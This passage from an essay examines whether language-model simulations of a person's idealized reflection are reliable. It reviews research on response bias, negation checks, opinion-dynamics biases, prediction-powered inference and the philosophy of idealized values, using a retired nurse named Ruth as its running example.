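*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires word some items in opposite directions, so a talkative person should agree with some and disagree with others. People's answers differed mainly because of their traits, while models' answers differed mainly because of response bias, a tendency to favor certain answers regardless of what the item says. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. More capable models still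 had some of this bias.

Imel and Qi (*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, 2026) tested whether this affects simulations in which agents influence one another. Each agent gives a probability that a claim is true after seeing its own previous probability and its neighbors'. The researchers replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. This leaves the information unchanged, so the two answers should add up to 1. Across 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, the two answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, added up to 1.18 on average. In a separate test with three small models, reversing the claim had two to ten times as much effect as paraphrasing it, so testing only paraphrases would have revealed much less of the problem.

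The error also persisted through repeated rounds. In all three models, two populations that started as exact mirror images no longer mirrored each other after five rounds. Imel and Qi could force consistency by averaging each answer with 100% minus the answer to the negated question, but by the last round the average was more accurate than the better of the two wordings in only one model. Passing the negation check is weak evidence of quality, since an agent that always answers 50% passes.

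### Three biases in one model

These checks cover one bias at a time, but a discussion can contain several at once. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) estimates three of these biases together, along with the agents' effect on each other.

The researchers used six models and twelve statements, such as "humans do possess free will" and "Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky", each with its negation. In every discussion, two agents from the same model received starting opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). The model wrote a short monologue from each agent's assigned point of view, and the agent received it as its own thoughts. The researchers ran 25 discussions on each topic for each of the 25 combinations of starting opinions. The agents exchanged arguments for five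 rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions and kept the questions and answers out of the agents' memory.

The model of these discussions treats each change of opinion as the result of four pulls. If x is the agent's current opinion and t the number of rounds so far, the expected change is

α·e^(−t/τ₁)·(y − x) + β₁·e^(−t/τ₂)·(±b − x) + β₂·e^(−t/τ₃)·(2 − x) + β₃·e^(−t/τ₄)·(z − x)

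Each pull is proportional to the agent's distance from a target and fades over time at its own rate:

- *Interaction* pulls towards y, the other agent's current opinion.
- *Topic bias* pulls towards b, a position that the model favors on this topic. Its sign reverses when the statement is negated.
- *Agreement bias* pulls towards +2, whether or not the statement is negated.
- *Anchoring bias* pulls towards z, the opinion with which the first speaker began. It applies only to the second speaker.

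The negated statements help separate topic bias from agreement bias. A model that favors free will should agree that humans have it and disagree that they don't, whereas a model with an agreement bias leans towards agreeing with both. Varying the starting opinions separates the topic bias from the interaction, because the other agent's position changes while b stays the same. The rest of the movement counts as noise, which in the model can be larger when the agent spreads its probability over several answers.

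Brockers and colleagues fitted this model by Bayesian inference, starting with a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and narrowing it with the data. The model let the strength of each pull differ by topic but assumed that these strengths varied around a common average. The table gives the median estimate of that average for each pull.

| Model | Interaction (α) | Topic (β₁) | Agreement (β₂) | Anchoring (β₃) |
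|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| DolphinMixtral-8x7B | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

These figures allow only rough comparisons because the pulls fade at different rates. For example, anchoring looks large in some rows but predicted almost nothing by itself. In all six models, topic bias predicted changes of opinion better than any other single pull. Interaction tended to be stronger than topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, but the agents' opinions also moved least in those two models, so this partly reflects weak biases rather than strong mutual influence.

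On the climate question, the favored position b was between 1.26 and 1.99 in five of the models, near strong agreement that climate change is an important issue. The data provided little information about Grok's b. On Bach and Stravinsky, b was closer to neutral in most models, between 0.14 and 0.77 in all but Llama.

The favored position often, but not always, matched the answer a model gave with no starting opinion. Llama leaned towards agreeing that humans have free will when asked directly (0.86), but its agents' opinions moved towards strong disagreement in discussion (b = −1.99). GPT-4o-mini showed the same reversal (1.00 and −1.69). A researcher who only removed Ruth's record could therefore identify the simulator's direct answer correctly and still be wrong about which way it pulls a deliberation. Direct answers could also be contradictory, as when Mixtral agreed equally (1.00) that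 humans have free will and that they don't.

Setting a starting opinion sometimes failed. When the researchers asked Llama for a monologue by someone strongly opposed to vaccination, one result began with a disclaimer that it was a conversational AI, then largely defended vaccines. The agent built from it scored 1.994 in favor before the discussion began. Anyone who tries the opposite-start check on Ruth should confirm that the persona starts with the opposite opinion.

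For one person and one question, this model can't separate values from priors. A pull towards Ruth's values and a pull towards the simulator's default would both appear as a pull towards some fixed position b. We can only tell them apart if b is allowed to differ between records. Brockers and colleagues did something close to this on climate change, estimating a separate b for each starting opinion. In most of the unmodified models, b had no clear relation to the agents' assigned opinion, and in Mixtral the relation was weak. After the researchers trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages, one for each level of agreement, b followed the assigned opinion much more closely.

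The agents in these discussions had only an opinion and a short monologue to work from, far less than Ruth's interview provides, and there were no human discussions for comparison. The models were also fairly small or built for low cost. But the same method would work with real records in place of assigned opinions. If b varied with the record under several simulators, that would be good evidence that the record influences where deliberations end.

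### What survives a change of simulators

Natural latents offer another way to check whether a conclusion depends on the simulator. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers several probability distributions P₁, ..., Pₖ over the same observations and a mixture of them with weights α₁, ..., αₖ. A latent Λ is a rule that assigns a value, or probabilities of values, to any set of observations, and the same rule is used under every distribution. According to the paper's theorem, if Λ stays approximately natural under the mixture when the weights change, it is approximately natural under each component.

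This is obvious if Λ stays natural for *all* possible weights, since one possibility is to put the whole weight on a single component. The more useful version requires only that the approximation error under the mixture be small and not respond to slight changes in the weights. For both mediation and redundancy, the mixture's error ε is then at least the weighted average of the components' errors:

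ε ≥ α₁ε₁ + ... + αₖεₖ

None of the errors can be negative, so component j's error is at most ε/αⱼ. The proof for mediation needs the condition on changing weights, but the bound for redundancy holds without it. With ten equally weighted simulators and a mixture error of 0.01 bits, the error under each simulator is at most 0.1 bits.

To apply this to simulated reflection, let each component be one simulator, with uncertainty over which of many people's records it receives. The observations are two large batches of runs for the same person and simulator, and Λ is the majority conclusion in the first batch. Suppose 99% of the weight is on a simulator that follows the record consistently and 1% is on one that effectively tosses a fair coin in every run. For the coin-tosser, the second batch gives no information about the majority in the first, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. The mixture's error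 is only about 0.01 bits, but dividing it by the coin-tosser's weight of 0.01 gives a bound of 1 bit for that simulator, which guarantees nothing. With equal weights, the mixture's error rises to about 0.5 bits, which is large enough to show the problem.

The researcher also has to require that Λ vary from person to person under each simulator, because being natural under every simulator isn't enough. Suppose one simulator almost always answers "may break" and another "may not", whatever the record. In a mixture of the two, the majority conclusion varies and each batch reveals it, so it is close to a natural latent whatever the weights. Under either simulator alone, the majority conclusion is practically constant, but it still meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. It is redundant because there is nothing left to learn about it, and it mediates because batches that ignore the record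 are independent of each other once the simulator is fixed.

Two kinds of shared prior can still pass. The first is a bias common to all the simulators. The requirement of variation would rule out simulators that gave everyone the same answer, but not ones with a smaller bias. Suppose each simulator estimates people's positions correctly and then adds two points on the 0–10 scale. If Λ is now the average score in a batch, rounded coarsely enough for both batches to give nearly the same value, it varies between people and stays approximately natural whatever the weights. But every simulator places someone whose real position is 4 at 6, on the other side of the midpoint. The 2×2 table couldn't reveal this common bias either.

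The simulators may also all share a stereotype. If each one concludes "may break" for every nurse and "may not" for every banker, the majority conclusion varies between people, appears in every batch, and stays the same when the weights change. This conclusion meets every requirement but carries no information about a person beyond their profession. A crossed design would count the stereotype entirely as the person's contribution.

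Simulators can also exaggerate the influence of political party. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested three families of models on three surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated people's answers as in real people's, and simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real ones. Because all three families exaggerated in the same direction, replacing one with another would not have removed the error. Raising the temperature or telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered the correlations, but by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

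Comparing the runs of the two retired nurses with opposite values would reveal a stereotype that completely overrode their interviews, but not one that gave profession three times its real weight, since the runs could still end differently. To find that error, the researcher would have to know how much profession matters among real nurses and bankers.

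## What data from real people can and cannot settle

If researchers asked real nurses and bankers about promises to the dead, they would learn how much profession matters and find any other error that all their simulators share. They wouldn't have to ask everyone. With simulated answers for a large population and real answers from a small sample of it, they can measure the difference between simulated and real answers in the sample and use it to correct the simulated average for the whole population.

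### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for predictions from any machine-learning system. Everyone in a small *labeled* sample has both a real answer, Y, and a simulated one, f. Everyone in a larger sample from the same population has only a simulated answer. The estimate of the population's average answer is

(average f in the large sample) + (average of Y − f in the labeled sample)

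Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 people reflecting on Ruth's question, and the simulated answers average 7.1 on the scale where 10 means that breaking the promise is clearly permissible. Five more people from the same population answer the question themselves, and the researcher simulates them too.

| Person | Real answer | Simulated answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
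| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Average | 5.4 | 7.4 | −2.0 |

The corrected estimate is 7.1 − 2.0, or 5.1. A two-point bias in every simulator, which could not be detected from the 2×2 table of people and simulators, cancels because it raises the average in the large sample by two and lowers the average gap by two. The same cancellation works for any simulator. The two simulated averages have the same expected value, so only the real answers affect the expected estimate. If a simulator ignored the records and always answered 9, the estimate would be 9 + (5.4 − 9), or 5.4, the average of the five real answers.

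A good simulator makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

where n is the number of labeled people and N the number of others. Five people are too few for a trustworthy margin. With 100 whose answers varied as much as these, it would be about 0.16 points, compared with 0.22 for the 100 real answers alone.

If the gaps between the simulated and real answers vary more than the real answers do, adding the simulations makes the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solved this in *PPI++* by using the data to set a weight λ on the simulated answers. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the real answers, and at λ = 1 it is the original estimate. They report that the tuned version is essentially never worse than either.

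The guarantee holds only if the simulator is independent of the labeled answers and both samples come from the same population, or the researcher can reweight them to match. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions then fail to improve precision but don't invalidate the result. If a developer had trained the simulator on those same five people's answers, their gaps would be smaller than everyone else's, and the correction would be too small.

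### Mixing real and simulated participants

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, turned this method into a way of planning experiments. Real participants' answers are the gold standard, and the language model's answers are additional observations that may or may not be informative. Before starting, the researcher works out which mix of expensive real answers and cheap simulated ones gives the most precision for the budget.

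The gain depends on what they call the PPI correlation, written ρ here. For a simple average, it is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. With the best choice of λ, n real answers and N simulated ones are as informative as this many real answers:

n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that, for decisions in moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 real ones. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even an unlimited supply of simulated decisions would raise the effective sample size only to about 11,400, a limit like the one on the effective number of runs. In another application, to two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

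The method also applies to comparisons, such as the difference between nurses' and bankers' average answers, so it can correct a stereotype that every simulator shares. This can matter a great deal even when the simulator is usually right. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which predicted answers were 90% accurate but the errors depended on the characteristics under study. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

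None of this corrects Ruth's own result. Suppose her simulated score is 8. Adjusting it by the average gap gives 6, but the gaps in the table range from −1 to −3. A larger labeled sample would make the average more precise but wouldn't reduce the variation between people. Estimating the gap for retired nurses alone would give a better average for that group. To learn Ruth's own gap, a researcher would need her answer, and then there would be no reason to simulate it.

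### Choosing between whole lives

Another problem with comparing simulated answers to published results is that the results may be in the model's training data. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoided this by questioning OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before releasing their human data.

The researchers showed people pairs of short biographies, from birth to death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had written 28 basic stories about work, family, hobbies and illness. The researchers then randomly varied the age at death between 60 and 90, the household income and the year of death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. About four weeks after the first round, many participants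 completed a second round that included one pair they had already seen. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs, telling it in the prompt only that it was an adult American. It answered either directly or after writing out some reasoning.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
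| Change in the model's value for a story per unit change in people's | – | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | – | +44% | +126% |
| Cost of hardship at work, compared with people's | – | −32% | +75% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It correctly predicted the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 points. Its valuations of the 28 basic stories, measured in income, were also similar to people's. For longevity and hardship, its direct answers were statistically compatible with people's valuations. With reasoning, it predicted individual choices slightly better, but its valuation of a long life exceeded people's by more than statistical uncertainty could explain.

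Because of the timing, GPT-5.4 could not have read these results, so this is better evidence than a match with published figures, which could come from memory. Its training text probably included earlier research on what people would pay for a longer life. That research might have helped it with income and longevity, but much less with the mixture of friendships, careers and disappointments in each story.

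But it didn't recover how people differ. After allowing for inconsistent answers, the researchers estimate that on average 20% of people preferred the story that the majority rejected. Even a model that always predicted the majority's preference correctly would have reached a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with individual choices. The study's estimates imply that GPT-5.4's usual choice would match a given person's underlying preference in about three quarters of pairs, although it repeated its own choices more than 90% of the time.

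The researchers then gave the model each participant's age, sex, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how much a long life mattered to them. The model's choices changed considerably but matched the participants' choices hardly any better. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. Park and Bernstein's results suggest that a two-hour interview would have helped more.

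For Ruth, the study supports the view that a simulator's prior can contain knowledge of what most people want. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because the typical participant spent 2.2 minutes on each pair.

### When nobody has done the reflecting

The correction needs real answers. The real answer to Ruth's question is what she would conclude after ideal reflection, and nobody has ever given an answer of that kind. Because the labeled sample is empty, the researcher has no gaps to average and can't correct whatever bias the simulated average contains. More money wouldn't help, because nobody can sample the outcomes of deliberations that never take place.

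Researchers can collect real answers to easier questions and hope that the corrections carry over to harder ones. They may not, even when the questions seem similar. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that simulated 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) concludes more generally that matching people on some tasks is not enough reason to expect a match on related ones.

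The most direct substitute is a group of people who really have deliberated. Researchers could recruit 200 people to spend a weekend discussing promises to the dead, and simulate the same people doing the same. They could then validly estimate what the wider population would conclude, on average, after such a weekend, if the volunteers were representative or the researchers could adjust for how they differed from that population. To estimate what people would conclude after longer reflection, they would have to assume that the simulator's average error stays the same as reflection continues. In the simulated replay of the Shin-Kori panel, the error in the models' average grew so much that a correction measured at the start would have left most of it.

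Researchers could also follow one person for years. If Ruth had given an interview at 41, a simulator could use it to predict her view at 61. This would test the simulator on a particular person over a long period, which the weekend cannot do. But Ruth might have changed her mind because she was widowed, or because her friends changed theirs, so treating her later view as the better guide to her values assumes that the change came from learning and thought. The researchers should also ask the older Ruth more than once, since people in the life-story study reversed about a quarter of their choices within weeks. And the simulator shouldn't have information about how public opinion moved in the meantime, which is hard to guarantee with a model trained on recent text.

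Ruth could also do a little of the reflecting now. Someone could give her the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, let her think for an afternoon, and ask her again a week later. Her answer would be evidence of what Ruth herself concludes when she reflects, but it would apply to a much longer reflection only if the first few hours indicate where that reflection would go. Whoever chooses the arguments and their order also has a prior, and the evidence depends on that person not steering her.

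Comparing simulated deliberation with the real person's can provide stronger evidence against a simulator than for it. Suppose almost all of Ruth's simulated deliberations firmly conclude within the first afternoon that she may break the promise, while the real Ruth spends her afternoon becoming more convinced that she may not. The simulation went wrong at the start, so there is little reason to trust its conclusion. If the two afternoons match, the remaining thousand years of simulated deliberation are still unchecked.

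### Preferences and the process behind behavior

Even with unlimited data on what people say and do, researchers would still have to infer people's values from their behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer an agent's preferences this way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone can't determine the preferences if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

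They divide an agent into preferences and a *planner*, the process that turns preferences into actions. Write R for the preferences, p for the planner and π for the behavior, so that π = p(R). The observer sees only π. But a planner that acts against its preferences would produce the same π from −R, the reversed preferences. A planner that produces π whatever the preferences are would fit any R.

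Suppose Ruth's interview mentions that she kept a promise to a dying patient even though it hurt the patient's daughter. She may care more about promises and have acted on that. She may care more about the living but have been too anxious about breaking her word to act on it. Or she may have had no view and done what she had said she would do. If each explanation is worked out fully enough, all three predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't decide between them.

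Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with a reasonable bias towards simplicity, an observer can't tell the true division between planner and preferences from others that would have very bad results if somebody acted on them. Reversing both the planner and the preferences makes an explanation hardly any more complicated, and leaving out preferences altogether may make it simpler. The observer has to add *normative assumptions*, and cannot derive these from observation alone. One such assumption might be that Ruth's calm judgments reveal her values better than what she does in a panic.

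Ruth's 950 runs might agree because of her values or because of the simulator's prior. An observer sees only the combined effect of the two, so more runs of the same simulator don't separate them.

The parallel fails where the researcher can intervene. A crossed design swaps records between simulators, but nobody can swap preferences between Ruth's planner and another person's. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't prevent researchers from measuring how much the record and the simulator each contribute to the count.

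The same obstacle arises one step earlier, in the record itself, because the record consists of behavior. What Ruth said and did came from her values together with her habits, fears and lapses, and changing the simulator doesn't separate those. To extrapolate from the kept promise, a simulator has to treat it as either a considered choice or a mistake, and assumptions it learned in training will determine which. Real deliberation also requires assumptions. People's answers after a weekend of discussion are still behavior, and someone has to assume that the discussion brought them closer to their own values and not just closer to the most confident speaker's.

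### Whether there is an answer to recover

So far, the difficulty has been finding where Ruth's reflection would end. Premise 1 of the argument from agreement is that something in her determines this, and there are serious reasons to doubt that premise.

One problem is indeterminacy. Suppose Ruth reads letters from people who regretted breaking their word to someone who had died, and also reads about families harmed by such promises. Whichever she reads first might shape how she understands everything afterwards, leading her to different conclusions from the same information. Under idealizing subjectivism, no independent fact about promises can show which order led her astray. Full information may not resolve the conflict, since knowing every consequence of a broken promise doesn't determine how much loyalty should count.

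Letting Ruth choose how to reflect doesn't solve the problem. Her present views about good reflection may conflict with one another, and they may be mistaken in the same ways as her other views. Using her idealized views would be circular, because idealizing them requires the kind of procedure she is trying to choose. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, since brainwashing could make her both devoted to promises and grateful for the brainwashing.

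The philosopher David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks why idealized attitudes should have authority. If we want to know the time, we trust someone with good eyesight and a working watch because these help them get it right. This explanation assumes that there is a correct time whatever anyone believes. Idealizing subjectivists deny that value is like this, so they need another reason to favor the attitudes Ruth would have if she were calm and well informed over the ones she has now.

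One reply is that some idealization only prevents mistakes about means, like Fred's about which box holds the diamond. Another is that Ruth herself treats her better-informed judgments as more authoritative, so the theory extends her own practice. Both replies have some force, but they cover limited cases. Ruth's uncertainty about promises isn't a mistake about means, and her ordinary practice may not settle what she should do after reading ten thousand books.

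A defender can also hope that all reasonable paths of reflection lead to the same answer, and on some questions they may. Ruth probably has no path to valuing cruelty for its own sake that she would now recognize as reasonable, even if her paths disagree about promises. Defenders can accept such disagreement as ordinary vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. On this view, Ruth's values are determinate where the paths she would accept agree, and indeterminate elsewhere. Where they are indeterminate, she may have to choose what kind of person to be. A simulator could show her where several paths lead, but the number of paths leading to each answer wouldn't settle her choice.

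Psychologists similarly worry that people often construct ordinary preferences while answering instead of recalling them. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked. Hullman and colleagues point to many surveys and experiments in which people give different answers to the same question on different occasions. They also cite research suggesting that only a minority of people hold coherent views across political issues.

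Inconsistent answers don't by themselves show that people have no settled preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the 26% of changed choices by assuming that everyone has a fixed preference in every pair but answers at random 30% of the time. The same figure would result if people had firm preferences in 49% of pairs, always followed them, and chose at random in the other 51%. Two or three answers per person to the same pair can't distinguish these explanations. If people don't remember their earlier answers, four answers would split two against two about 10% of the time under the first explanation and 19% under the second.

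Idealizing subjectivism is compatible with people constructing many of their views when asked. It doesn't require Ruth to have a view about promises beforehand, only that reflection would lead her to one. She might construct her first answer from whatever came to mind and still reach the same settled view from any starting point. The theory faces a problem if the wording of the question or the order of the arguments still determines her conclusion however long she thinks.

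### When unanimity is the error

Suppose Ruth's reflection would end in "may break the promise" on 60% of the paths she would accept as reasonable, and in "may not" on the rest. A faithful simulator that chose among those paths at random would reach "may break the promise" in about 600 of 1,000 runs, not 950. A count of 950 gets the majority right, but it makes an open question look settled and hides the spread that Yudkowsky wanted his AI to detect.

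Whether the runs can show this spread depends on how the researcher sets them up. If all thousand present the same arguments in the same order, they follow a single path of deliberation, or a few similar ones, and could all agree, correctly, on the conclusion Ruth would reach that way. To learn whether her values settle the question, the researcher also has to vary the path, for example by changing the order of the arguments or which side speaks last.

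Experiments with real people can show how much changes such as a different order should affect conclusions, at least over short periods. Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 people to one of two orders, and 70% of one group and 50% of the other conclude "may break". Sampling error aside, at least 20% of people would have reached a different conclusion in the other order. The true share could be higher, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For each person whose conclusion depends on the order, a faithful simulator should give a different answer in each order, so its answers should split about evenly if half the runs use each order. A simulator whose answer for each person never changes with the order must be wrong about at least 20% of people.

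For a simulator to be faithful, disagreement between its runs has to depend on the path, since a higher temperature can also produce disagreement. Runs should largely agree when the order is the same and diverge when it changes, by about as much as real people's conclusions do. If a simulator passed this test on questions where people's conclusions depend on the order, its agreement across paths on other questions would deserve more weight, because we would know that its runs can diverge when the order changes. But the test covers only as much reflection as people are willing to do, and it measures an average across them, so it can't show whether Ruth's conclusion depends on the order.
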